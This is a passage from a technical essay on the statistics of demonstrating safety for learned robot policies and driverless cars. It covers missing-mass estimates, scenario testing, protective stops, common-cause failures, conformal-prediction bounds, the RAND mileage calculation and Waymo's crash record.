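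The 0.4% estimate has a standard error of about √(40 + 2 × 20) ÷ 10,000, or 0.09 percentage points, if 20 further types occur exactly twice. This formula works well only when many types are rare. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error for the least favourable distribution is about 0.61/n to 0.62/n. With 10,000 episodes, this is a typical error of 0.78 percentage points, nearly twice the estimate. If no type in the log occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero, but by the rule of three a single unseen type could still account for 0.03% of episodes.

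The estimate also assumes that episodes are independent. If a shelf collapses and blocks an aisle for an afternoon, the log may contain 200 episodes with a blocked aisle. This type then counts as common even though the shelf collapsed only once, which makes the estimate of the missing share too low. Counting the days on which each type occurs instead of the episodes reduces this error.

### How the definition of a type changes the estimate

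A tester can get almost any estimate of the missing share from the same log by changing what counts as a type. If the only types are "person within reach" and "nobody within reach", each occurs hundreds of times in 10,000 episodes, and the estimate is zero. If a type specifies the position of every box to the millimetre, no two episodes have the same type, and the estimate is 100%.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, divided 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors on two people into progressively finer types. Dividing by activity gave 14 types, adding the tilt of the chest sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. Each refinement increased the share of recordings in types with too few examples. On another dataset with still finer types, about 95% belonged to types with fewer than five examples.

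Pal and colleagues present their method as an extension of Good–Turing, but they calculate these results, including the 95%, from observed frequencies, which give a type that never occurred a share of zero. The 95% therefore doesn't estimate what the data lack. Their comparison does show how strongly the result depends on the types.

For a safety test, a type should be narrow enough that the trials within it represent all of its episodes. With a learned policy, nobody knows in advance how narrow that is. A catalogue might treat all workers in the aisle as one type while the network fails to recognise those in grey jackets. The calculated missing share could then be zero even if no trial included a grey jacket. Driving research has the same difficulty. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) notes that a collection of scenarios can score high on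 coverage and still lack relevant aspects of the data. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, finds that coverage claims from clustering methods depend on whether the chosen features are complete.

The tester should at least define the types before looking at the log and report the estimate at several levels of detail. Coarse types can only make the estimated missing share too low, so a high estimate from them is already a reason to collect more data.

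### RoboGate's map of the failure boundary

*ROBOGATE* tests simulated robots over a range of conditions without estimating how often each occurs. Its main experiments use a scripted controller, not a learned policy, to pick up and place objects. For a Franka arm, the conditions vary in eight parameters, including the object's friction, mass and size, the number of obstacles, and errors in the joint positions.

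In the first stage, the simulation spread 10,000 runs evenly over the parameter ranges for the Franka and another 10,000 for a UR5e, an arm with a suction gripper. In the second stage, 10,000 more Franka runs covered the ranges where between 30% and 70% of the first runs had succeeded. A logistic regression on the 20,000 Franka runs gave a formula for the boundary where half the attempts succeed. With m as the object's mass in kilograms, the friction coefficient at the boundary is

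(1.469 + 0.419m) ÷ (3.691 − 1.400m).

This gives 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object. The paper's text gives 0.62 for the 1 kg object, so anyone using the boundary as an operating limit should check it first.

With the same controller, the Franka failed in 66.7% of the first-stage runs and 36.1% of the second-stage runs. Only the choice of conditions had changed. Neither figure is a failure rate for a warehouse, because no warehouse supplies objects in the proportions used in either stage.

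To get an overall failure rate, the tester has to combine the map of failures by condition with an operating profile, which lists how often each condition occurs. Suppose a robot fails on 80% of slippery boxes and 1% of others. In a warehouse where 1% of boxes are slippery, it fails on 1.8% of all boxes. Where 20% are slippery, it fails on 16.8%. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo's scenario library has no weights for how often each scenario occurs, so it isn't meant to estimate an overall crash rate.

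Even with a profile, RoboGate's map would be of little use for a target near 10⁻⁸ per episode. RoboGate classifies conditions as safe if at least 70% of attempts succeed, and it concentrates its extra runs where success and failure are about equally likely. A robot that meets the target would have to operate far from those conditions, where a model fitted to frequent failures can't reliably estimate the probability of very rare ones. RoboGate also counts missed grasps and timeouts as failures, though these usually endanger nobody.

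RoboGate separately tested seven learned policies on a fixed list of 68 scenarios. All seven failed every scenario, while a scripted controller succeeded in all of them. One of the policies, a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, had scored 97.65% on an academic benchmark in another simulator. The paper attributes the drop to the change of simulator, but the objects, workspace and camera placement also differed. The scripted controller's success rules out some faults in the test setup, but probably not faults in the camera images, which such a controller doesn't normally need.

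The same GR00T version had no collisions in the 68 runs, all of which ended in missed grasps. If the scenarios had been drawn at random from service, this result would bound its collision probability at 4.3% per run. They came from a chosen list, so even that bound doesn't apply.

### Whether scenario testing finds more faults

Supporters of scenario testing value it largely for finding faults that random operation would take too long to reveal. *SceML* (2021) calls it a more direct way to find critical traffic situations than accumulating mileage. There is also some evidence from robots. *RoboMD* ranks scenarios, including untried ones, by how likely a manipulation policy is to fail in them, then retrains the policy on the likely failures. In one experiment, retraining raised the policy's accuracy from 67.9% to 92.8%.

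In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025, ITSC conference on intelligent transport), Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues accept that scenario testing may find more faults, but object that this doesn't necessarily make a vehicle safer, because some faults would cause a failure only once in thousands of years. They also point out that scenario testing has no established rule for when to stop, and that even testing every scenario in a catalogue leaves the remaining risk unknown.

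They adapt a model from software testing to compare the two approaches. A system has one fault, which causes a failure with probability q in a randomly chosen scenario, and developers remove the fault if a test reveals it. After t random tests, the expected failure probability is

q × (1 − q)ᵗ.

After scenario testing with tᵢ tests in class i, it is

q × Π (1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ,

where dᵢ is the probability that a test in class i reveals the fault. Scenario testing does better if it puts more tests where the fault is than random testing would, and worse if it puts fewer there.

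The warehouse catalogue illustrates both cases. One tester runs 10,000 encounters drawn at random from service, and another runs 2,000 in each of the five classes. The table gives each tester's probability of finding a fault.

| Fault | Dangerous failures per hour | Random encounters | Equal numbers per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affects one in 500 children behind pallets | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.07% | 98% |
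| Affects one in 5,000 workers walking past | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 81% | 33% |

Scenario testing almost always finds the rare fault, which random testing almost always misses, but the common fault causes 2,500 times as many dangerous failures. If a policy has both faults, its expected dangerous-failure rate after repairs is about 9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour with random testing and about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour with scenario testing.

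The case for scenario testing gets stronger as the policy improves. Once developers have removed the common fault, the rare one still causes dangerous failures at a fifth of the permitted rate. Finding it with 95% probability takes about 45 million random encounters but only 1,500 staged ones. However, testers will stage those encounters only if someone has listed "children behind pallets" as a condition to test. Random sampling of real operation can eventually reveal faults in conditions that nobody listed.

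Zhao and colleagues' model also assumes that a repair introduces no new faults, but retraining a network may introduce some. They note that scenario tests can still support a claim about the failure rate if the tester accounts for real frequencies both across and within the classes.

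## Dividing the demonstration between policy and protective function

A protective function, such as a stop with its own sensors, can halt the warehouse robot's arm when the policy is about to hurt someone. A person then gets hurt only if the policy errs and the stop also fails. This can make the demonstration far shorter, because a tester can examine the policy and the stop separately.

### Demand rate and failure on demand

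Let d be the number of demands per hour that the policy creates, and q the probability that the stop fails on such a demand. The dangerous-failure rate is then

λ = d × q.

With 10⁻³ demands per hour and 10⁻³ failures per demand, λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour, exactly the warehouse robot's limit.

The undivided test takes 3.0 million hours. Each factor is a thousand times larger than the target, so demonstrating it takes about a thousandth as much testing. If the robot runs for 3,700 hours without a demand, d is at most 10⁻³ per hour with 97.5% confidence. If the stop then succeeds in all 3,700 staged demands, q is at most 10⁻³ with the same confidence. Both bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence. A hundred robots could run the 3,700 hours in a day and a half, and a test rig that stages one demand a minute would need less than three days.

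A tester who only wants to bound the product dq needs even less testing. The chance of no demands in T hours and no failures in n staged demands is about e^(−(dT + qn)). For a given λ = dq, the sum dT + qn is smallest when its two terms are equal, which makes it 2√(λTn). Setting this to 3.0 gives T × n ≈ 2.2/λ, so 1,500 hours and 1,500 demands are enough. This shorter test does not show that d and q each meet their own limits, so if one part of the system changes, the tester can't reuse the result for the other.

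Dividing the demonstration saves time because testers stage the demands instead of waiting for the policy to produce them. At 10⁻³ demands per hour, the policy would take 3.7 million hours to produce 3,700 demands, which is longer than the undivided test.

The more often a policy creates danger, the more reliable the protective stop must be, and the number of staged demands needed to test it rises in proportion. The table's figures are for 97.5% confidence in each factor and assume a rig that runs continuously at one demand a minute.

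| Limit on demands per hour | Demand-free hours | Limit on failures per demand | Failure-free demands | Time on one rig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,700 | 10⁻³ | 3,700 | 2.6 days |
| 10⁻² | 370 | 10⁻⁴ | 37,000 | 26 days |
| 0.1 | 37 | 10⁻⁵ | 370,000 | 8 months |
| 1 | 3.7 | 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 million | 7 years |

### Broken stops and misjudged scenes

A rate of 10⁻³ demands per hour is about nine a year. According to Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), IEC 61508 counts anything above one a year as high-demand mode. The stop's SIL therefore depends on its rate of dangerous failures per hour, and the manufacturer can't claim a SIL from a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand.

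In this mode, the rate of hazardous events equals the stop's own rate of dangerous failures, according to IEC text reproduced in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* This makes sense for faults that persist. If a relay welds shut and nobody notices, the stop will fail at one of the next nine demands that year, so almost every such fault leads to a hazardous event.

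The staged demands hardly test for these faults, because a relay that survives three days on a rig may still fail in its second year. Engineers instead calculate the rate of these faults from component data. In the Siemens example that Ding and colleagues cite, a complete emergency-stop function, from the button to the two contactors that cut the power, fails dangerously 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. The rate for a stop triggered by a scanner would be different, but if it were similar, it would use up less than 1% of the warehouse robot's allowance.

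The rest of the allowance covers cases where the hardware works but the stop misclassifies what is in the scene, for example a crouching worker as a box. Each demand carries a new chance of such a failure, so d × q is the right formula and staged demands can measure q.

### Safety violations by current policies

At 60 episodes an hour, 10⁻³ demands per hour means one demand in 60,000 episodes. In two simulation benchmarks from 2026, current policies broke safety rules much more often than that.

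Huang and colleagues ran each policy 50 times on every task. On 50 kitchen tasks, each policy broke at least one rule in 29% to 42% of its episodes. On 40 simpler tabletop tasks, the share was 3% to 27%. In the kitchen, the share rose from 12% for the shortest tasks to 60% for the longest. People who operated the simulated robot by hand broke rules in 0.73% of the cases where a rule applied, compared with 6.6% for the policies. The human rate is probably too low, because it comes only from recordings of successful demonstrations.

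The three versions of one model each committed about five rule violations per hundred opportunities, although their success rates ranged from 17.8% to 54.7%. A developer therefore can't assume that a policy that completes more tasks will also make fewer demands on the stop.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESTAGE*, built 97 simulated tasks that each contain a hazard and can be completed safely. In one, the robot has to move a coffee can that has a bottle standing on it. A policy that simply picks up the can completes the task and knocks the bottle down. Four policies attempted each task 30 times with the ordinary instruction:

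| Type of hazard | Tasks | Completed | Completed safely | Broke the safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present before the robot moves the object | 27 | 30.5% | 3.8% | 91.8% |
| Arises while the robot moves it | 40 | 34.8% | 17.1% | 67.9% |
| Remains after the robot has put it down | 30 | 35.2% | 5.6% | 52.1% |
| All | 97 | 33.7% | 9.8% | 69.7% |

About 71% of the successful episodes were unsafe. Adding a general request for safety to the instruction changed little. When the instruction described the specific hazard, completed tasks fell to 22.0% and violations rose slightly, to 71.6%. A low violation rate can be misleading. The policy GR00T N1.7 broke the fewest rules about how it left objects, but it completed only about a tenth of its tasks and may rarely have got far enough to break them.

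Luo and colleagues compared their automatic scoring with human judgements of 240 videos. The reviewers judged about 96% of the episodes it flagged to be violations, and it flagged about 99% of the violations they saw, so the 69.7% figure is probably a fair count for these tasks. Because every task was designed to contain a hazard, the figure isn't a rate for any workplace.

A rule violation doesn't necessarily injure anyone or even place a demand on the stop, because the rules in both benchmarks concern objects and fixtures, not people. For example, a lemon rolling out of a bin is a violation in Luo and colleagues' tests, and touching clean dishes after raw food is a violation in Huang and colleagues' tests.

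Suppose the warehouse robot broke some such rule in 30% of its episodes, or 18 times an hour. To keep demands at 10⁻³ per hour, at most one violation in 18,000 can put a person in danger. If people are within reach in three of every sixty episodes, about 0.9 violations an hour happen next to someone, and at most one in 900 of those can require the stop. Neither benchmark measures how many violations near people would require it. Both also miss an arm that breaks no rule about objects but swings through the place where a worker is standing. The tester has to measure the demand rate in the warehouse itself, and it could well be closer to the bottom of the first table than to the top.

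Conventional robot cells stop the robot whenever anyone comes near, whatever the policy is doing, so the rate of demands on the stop depends on people's movements. With three encounters an hour, the stop may fail at most once in three million demands. No practical test can show this, but a calculation from component data can support it for a simple, certified scanner. The drawback is that the robot stops three times an hour, usually unnecessarily.

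### Demands that resemble the policy's mistakes

The formula λ = d × q holds whenever q is the probability that the stop fails on the demands this policy actually produces, even if the policy and the stop do not fail independently. But testers measure q on demands they stage themselves, such as a dummy pushed into the arm's path in good light.

Suppose the policy misjudges one encounter in 3,000, which gives 10⁻³ demands on the stop per hour, and the stop fails on one staged demand in a thousand. Both use the same camera, and in one encounter in 100,000 low sun blinds it, so both miss the worker. These encounters alone cause 3 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, thirty times the target. The stop would fail on about 3% of the policy's real demands, or about 110 in 3,700. None of those failures would appear if the tester staged every demand in good light.

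*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the LHC particle accelerator, treats this as a common-cause failure. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that two barriers fail separately, and q_cc is the probability that one cause defeats both, the probability that both fail is

q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂.

In the warehouse example, q₁ × q₂ is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter and q_cc is 10⁻⁵, so the common cause accounts for nearly all the risk. Meeting the target would require a q_cc below about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Showing this by testing alone would take at least nine million encounters, as many as the undivided test.

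The developer therefore has to rule out common causes mainly by design. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends barriers that rely on different physical quantities, technologies, signal paths, means of acting and power sources. The warehouse robot, for example, could have a laser scanner with its own brake circuit. The scanner might then keep working when sunlight blinds the camera, but a pallet could still hide a worker from both.

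Independent barriers can also be too weak or act too late. Ding and colleagues left their robot's own laser-based obstacle stop out of their safety argument because they had not established its performance level or its independence.

Experience with conventional systems suggests caution about claims that channels fail independently. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) summarises experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others, in which diverse channels repeatedly failed together more often than independent ones would have. On average, diversity reduced the probability of failure on demand by a factor of 10 to 100. If adding a stop to a policy with 10⁻³ demands per hour achieved only that reduction, the robot would still have between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour. A simple stop with its own type of sensor may do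 better, but the developer would need evidence that it does.

A study of driverless freight trains, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), tries to provide such evidence for two channels that detect obstacles in camera images. For each channel, it records which pixels were essential to the decision, then tests whether the two sets of pixels are statistically independent. From this it concludes that the channels also miss obstacles independently, so their miss probabilities can be multiplied. Fog, snow and sandstorms can degrade the images for both channels, so the study claims independence only when this detectable common cause is absent. Inferring independent misses from independent sets of pixels is debatable, since two networks could rely on different parts of a dark obstacle at night and both miss it. Testing both channels on the same difficult scenes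 would check more directly whether their misses are independent.

Retraining the policy also changes the demands on the protective function. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022) simulated the testing of a car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor. Further training of the controller sometimes made the monitor less effective. In some cases, the controller considered alone became safer while the car as a whole became less safe.

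This can happen when training removes mainly the mistakes that the monitor would have caught anyway. Suppose the warehouse policy produces 10⁻³ demands per hour, and the stop always handles the easy 90% but fails on 1% of the rest, so λ is 10⁻⁶. Retraining then removes all the easy demands but doubles the hard ones. Demands fall to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, a fifth of the old rate, but the stop now fails on 1% of them, so λ rises to 2 × 10⁻⁶. A tester who combined the new demand rate with the old q of 10⁻³ would calculate 2 × 10⁻⁷, ten times too low. After retraining, the tester has to check what kinds of demand the new policy produces as well as how many.

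### How Thumm and colleagues bound their failure rate

A tester can replay a system's recorded mistakes instead of inventing demands. Thumm and colleagues do this for their human-motion predictor, a protective function that itself contains learned components and stops the robot only when a collision is possible.

Every four milliseconds, the system checks the robot's next small movement and the full stop that would follow it. The robot makes the movement only if the person cannot get in its way before the robot stands still. Otherwise, it carries out the stop from the previous check. Checks based on ISO 13855, a standard on the placement of safety equipment, assume that every body part can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction. This assumption rules out a large space around the person (a median of 0.69 m³ in the tests).

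Thumm and colleagues shrink that space with conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's past errors into a margin with a guaranteed coverage. It works in four steps:

1. From two seconds of past movement, a network predicts the positions of 13 joints over the next 0.4 seconds and gives an uncertainty for each.
2. On recordings kept out of training, the team divides each prediction error by the uncertainty that the network gave for it.
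3. For each joint and time step, they find the value that about 99.99% of these ratios stay below.
4. In operation, they draw a sphere around each predicted joint, with a radius equal to that value times the current uncertainty.

Each sphere contains the true joint position with at least 99.99% probability, provided the new movement is exchangeable with the calibration recordings, meaning it could just as well have been one of them. The method needs no assumption about how the network works or how its errors are distributed. The median volume falls to 0.09 m³, 7.6 times smaller than with the 2 m/s rule.

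In the 436 failed predictions, at least one joint left its sphere. Consecutive predictions share 49 of their 50 input poses, so the team estimated an effective sample size from how long failures persist from one prediction to the next. Using that sample size, it calculated an upper limit of 1.30% on the probability of a failed prediction.

Few failed predictions lead to contact, because the person is usually nowhere near the arm. The team replayed them at random positions within 10 metres of the simulated robot, at random moments of a recorded pick-and-place movement. The four contacts in 2.65 × 10¹¹ placements give a Clopper–Pearson upper limit of 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ contacts per failed prediction, more than five times the observed share. With 900,000 checks an hour, the bound is

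900,000 × 0.0130 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

Each of the two limits holds with 99.9995% confidence, so the product holds with 99.999%.

### What the bound depends on

The 99.999% confidence level accounts only for chance variation in the recordings and placements, not for errors in the assumptions. At that level, the bound is only 5% below the limit for PL d, so a small error in the assumptions is enough to put it over the limit. At 95% confidence, the same data would give a bound below 4.6 × 10⁻⁷, so an assessor could accept lower confidence in return for a larger margin against such errors.

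All the test recordings come from one person. The effective sample size corrects for overlap between predictions but not for differences between people, and counting each person as one trial would leave a single trial. The calibration recordings come from one other person. The spheres missed 1.6 joint positions in 10,000 on the test recordings, although the calibration aimed for at most one. This suggests that the two people differ, though chance may explain part of the gap. If the network failed just 6% more often on another worker, the bound for that worker would be above 10⁻⁶.

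The 2.65 × 10¹¹ placements also provide much less information than that many independent trials would, because they reuse the same 436 failed predictions about 600 million times each. They measure very precisely how often those failures lead to contact, but not how often other failures would. Even if the 436 were independent, up to 0.7% of all failed predictions could be of a kind that never appeared among them. Contact in one placement in ten million doesn't seem an extreme rate for such failures, since the person is in the robot's path about 4% of the time. If they led to contact at that rate, the bound would have to be above 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and more placements of the same 436 failures would not reveal this.

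Random placement also separates movements from the places where people make them. Workers reach for the box in the gripper, where the arm may hide their hands from a camera. If predictions fail more often close to the robot, the simulation underestimates the share of failures that lead to contact. Closeness to the robot would then make both prediction failure and contact more likely, which is the shared-cause problem within a single protective function.

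The assumed exposure of 2.3 minutes an hour matters just as much. If the failure rate is proportional to exposure, another seven or eight seconds an hour in the robot's path would use up the remaining margin.

The team left out recorded movements faster than 2 m/s because the ISO model assumes that nobody moves faster. Conventional protective stops rely on the same assumption, but a worker who trips and falls towards the arm may move faster. The system also assumes that exactly one person is present throughout. A monitor is meant to protect against unfamiliar inputs, but it flagged only two of the 436 failed predictions.

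Larger spheres would be a better remedy than more placements. The team also tested a version with one threshold for the whole predicted movement instead of one for each joint and time step. It produced no contacts, and its bound was fifty times lower, at 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The median volume rose to 0.41 m³, still below that of the 2 m/s rule, but in the worst 5% of cases the volume exceeded 6.3 m³, about twice that rule's figure. The robot would therefore make more needless stops, but the bound could tolerate a large error in the assumptions about people.

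Thumm and colleagues limit their claim to their test distribution and do not consider the bound sufficient for PL d. A fault-tolerant design such as ISO 13849-1's Category 3 must survive any single hardware fault, and their one-channel system cannot. They leave tests on a larger and more varied set of movements to future work. They also tried the system on a real arm, which always stopped before the operator could reach it, but they don't report the number of trials, so this result doesn't provide another bound.

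### When stopping is dangerous

The division so far assumes that a stopped robot is safe. For a walking humanoid, stopping can cause the accident. Cutting the power makes it fall, and Ding and colleagues warn that braking too hard can also tip it over. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stand still.

Let s be the number of stops per hour, including unnecessary ones, and f the probability that a stop ends in a fall that endangers someone. The dangerous-failure rate becomes

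λ = d × q + s × f.

For the wheeled warehouse robot, f is close to zero, although a hard stop with a heavy box held high might tip the load. For a humanoid, s × f may be the larger term.

Ding and colleagues tested one such stop on a Unitree G1, a small commercial humanoid that carried a cube between two stations. If the robot loses its wireless link to the safety controller, it must come to a balanced standstill. They cut the link three times in each of four ways: switching off the access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging the wired connection and halting the safety controller. In all 12 trials the robot came to a standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling.

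Twelve trials without a fall give an upper bound of 22% on the probability of a fall, with 95% confidence, provided the trials represent service. The four methods varied how the signal was lost, but whether the robot falls depends on its own reaction, which varies with where it is in its stride. At one stop an hour, a 22% probability would mean a fall every four and a half hours on average. To meet a target of 10⁻⁶ per hour at that rate of stops, the probability of a dangerous fall per stop would have to be at most 10⁻⁶. Demonstrating this takes 3.0 million stops without a dangerous fall. If the developer could show that at most one fall in a hundred would reach a person, 30,000 stops without any fall would be enough.

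A stop must also come early enough. ISO 13855 sets the minimum distance between a light curtain and the hazard as

S = K × T + C,

where K is the speed of an approaching person (1.6 m/s for walking), T is the total time until the machine stands still, and C is an allowance for how far a hand can get through before the curtain detects it. Ding and colleagues add up a worst-case T of about 1.1 seconds, most of which is the robot's own stopping time. The distance is then about 1.8 m plus C, more than the shorter side of their 3 m by 1.5 m cell, and the robot may also be walking towards the person. The 1.1 seconds rests on measured stops, so a slower one remains possible. The 12 trials likewise leave room for up to 22% of stops after a lost link to take longer than 1.3 seconds.

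On a wheeled robot, a developer who doubts the stop can make it more sensitive, which lowers q and only reduces working time. On a humanoid, this also raises s, and the robot could fall at every unnecessary stop. Ding and colleagues point to a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop without falling and triggers the stop before that becomes impossible. The monitor might lower f considerably, but it is another component trained from data, and they note that it does not by itself provide the failure rate that certification needs.

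## The miles-driven argument and evidence from deployed fleets

Every hour that vehicles or robots spend in service adds to their safety record, and a large fleet can log more hours in a month than a test site could in years. Self-driving cars are the best-documented case. People have argued for a decade over how many miles these cars must drive to prove they are safe, and one company has now driven almost as many as the best-known estimate requires.

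### The RAND calculation

Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, uses human drivers in the United States as its benchmark. In 2013, those drivers covered nearly 3 trillion miles, with 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

The easiest claim to support is that self-driving cars kill people no more often than human drivers do. At 95% confidence, the zero-failure formula requires 3.0 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile), or 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

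Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes many more miles, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of deaths observed. It requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers.

To show that the cars are better than people, let λ₀ be the human death rate and λ₁ the cars' lower one. The required mileage is

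n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (λ₀ − λ₁))².

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the cars better to 5%, and the 0.842 gives cars that are better an 80% chance of passing. The required n is 11 billion miles if the cars' death rate is 20% lower, and 215 billion if it is only 5% lower. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's figures for all three claims.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
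|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Driving 275 million miles without a death would therefore support only the claim that the cars' death rate is no higher than the human rate. Cars with a rate 20% lower than the human one would have only a 9% chance of driving that far without a death.

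The formula for n uses a normal approximation, which fails when the test would produce only a few deaths. For cars with a tenth of the human death rate, it gives 70 million miles, fewer than the 275 million that even perfect cars would need. An exact calculation gives 435 million miles with at most one death.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving could not establish whether autonomous cars were safe before they went on sale. The largest fleet they discuss, Google's, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years, with 11 crashes, two of which injured someone.

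### Crashes as earlier evidence

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, posted to a system-safety mailing list a few days after the report appeared, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. From RAND's graph, he read that this would require about one million miles, which a hundred cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each. (RAND's table gives 1.6 million for reported crashes.) He argued that seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars will still have them.

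Kalra and Paddock agree that a few million miles could be enough to demonstrate low crash and injury rates, but only if the cars have no crashes or injuries in those miles. The disagreement is over what a low crash rate implies about deaths. The death rate is the crash rate multiplied by deaths per crash, which for human drivers is about one death per 174 reported crashes. Bishop's argument works only if this ratio is the same for driverless cars. If they crashed half as often as human drivers but their crashes were three times as deadly, they would kill 50% more people per mile. Seat belts and airbags also don't protect pedestrians.

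Measuring the severe share of contacts during the same test does not shorten the test. Suppose a robot makes 100 light contacts with people in 1,000 hours and none is severe. The contact rate is about 0.1 per hour, and by the rule of three at most 3% of contacts are severe. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻³ severe contacts per hour, the same bound the tester would get by applying the rule of three directly to the 1,000 hours. Counting mild events shortens the test only if the severe share comes from another source, such as data on human drivers or a physical limit on the force of a contact.

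Disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over, are even less severe. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety decisions on the trend in disengagements. A developer could eliminate many harmless causes of takeovers without fixing the rare ones that would have killed someone.

### Waymo's record by severity

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo (2026) put its pace at more than 4 million miles a week, nearly ten times that of RAND's hypothetical hundred cars. (Two million a week, the figure in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), doesn't fit the 50 million miles that Waymo added in the second quarter.)

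Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and compares its count with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published percentages and differences. The intervals are exact Poisson limits on Waymo's count and treat the human rate as known.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
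|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

These figures also suggest that the human ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes, which Bishop's reply assumes, doesn't carry over to Waymo. In the human benchmark, about one injury crash in 18 was serious or fatal. At that ratio, about ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been that severe, but three were. If the human ratio did apply, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be less than 1%.

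In this case, the ratio moved in the safe direction, probably because the mix of crashes changed. Front-to-rear collisions make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and 17% of human drivers' injury crashes, while injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares crash types for every company that files federal crash reports. It doesn't use mileage, so it gives no rates, but it notes that if the rate of one crash type falls by more than the total rate, that type's share of crashes must also fall.

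Another company's mix of crashes could change for the worse. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that side-on collisions made up 12 of 41 driverless crashes at Cruise, a former competitor, and 11 of 64 at Waymo. These numbers are small. Stronger evidence comes from a single event that was enough to end Cruise's programme and could hardly have been predicted from a count of minor collisions: a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

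### Comparisons by others

Two papers by Waymo researchers in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* introduced the method that Waymo still uses. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers had. The second extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven crash types. The early result isn't surprising, because larger improvements take fewer miles to demonstrate. RAND's table gives 161 million miles for a 20% improvement in the injury rate, but an exact calculation for an 80% improvement gives about eight million.

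Teoh and colleagues provide the main check from outside Waymo, although they too rely on the company for the mileage. They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents across all companies. They then read the accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that met or might have met this test. The table compares its crash rates with those in police records covering 222 billion miles of human driving.

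| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate ÷ human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| With non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The overall reduction of 68% is well established, but the figures for pedestrians and cyclists are too imprecise to show a difference. Waymo's own, larger dataset has 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and 9 with cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

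The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias in the injury figures, though having fewer people at risk may also be a real benefit. It is unknown whether anyone was hurt in seven further crashes. Counting unknown cases as injuries for both Waymo and human drivers reduces the improvement from 81% to about 75%.

### Disputes over the human baseline

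Critics cited by Infobae object that Waymo compares new, sensor-laden cars with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result might mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo addressed part of this objection by studying insurance claims. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), over 25.3 million miles Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. But drunk and distracted people also drive new cars, so the study doesn't show how Waymo compares with an attentive driver.

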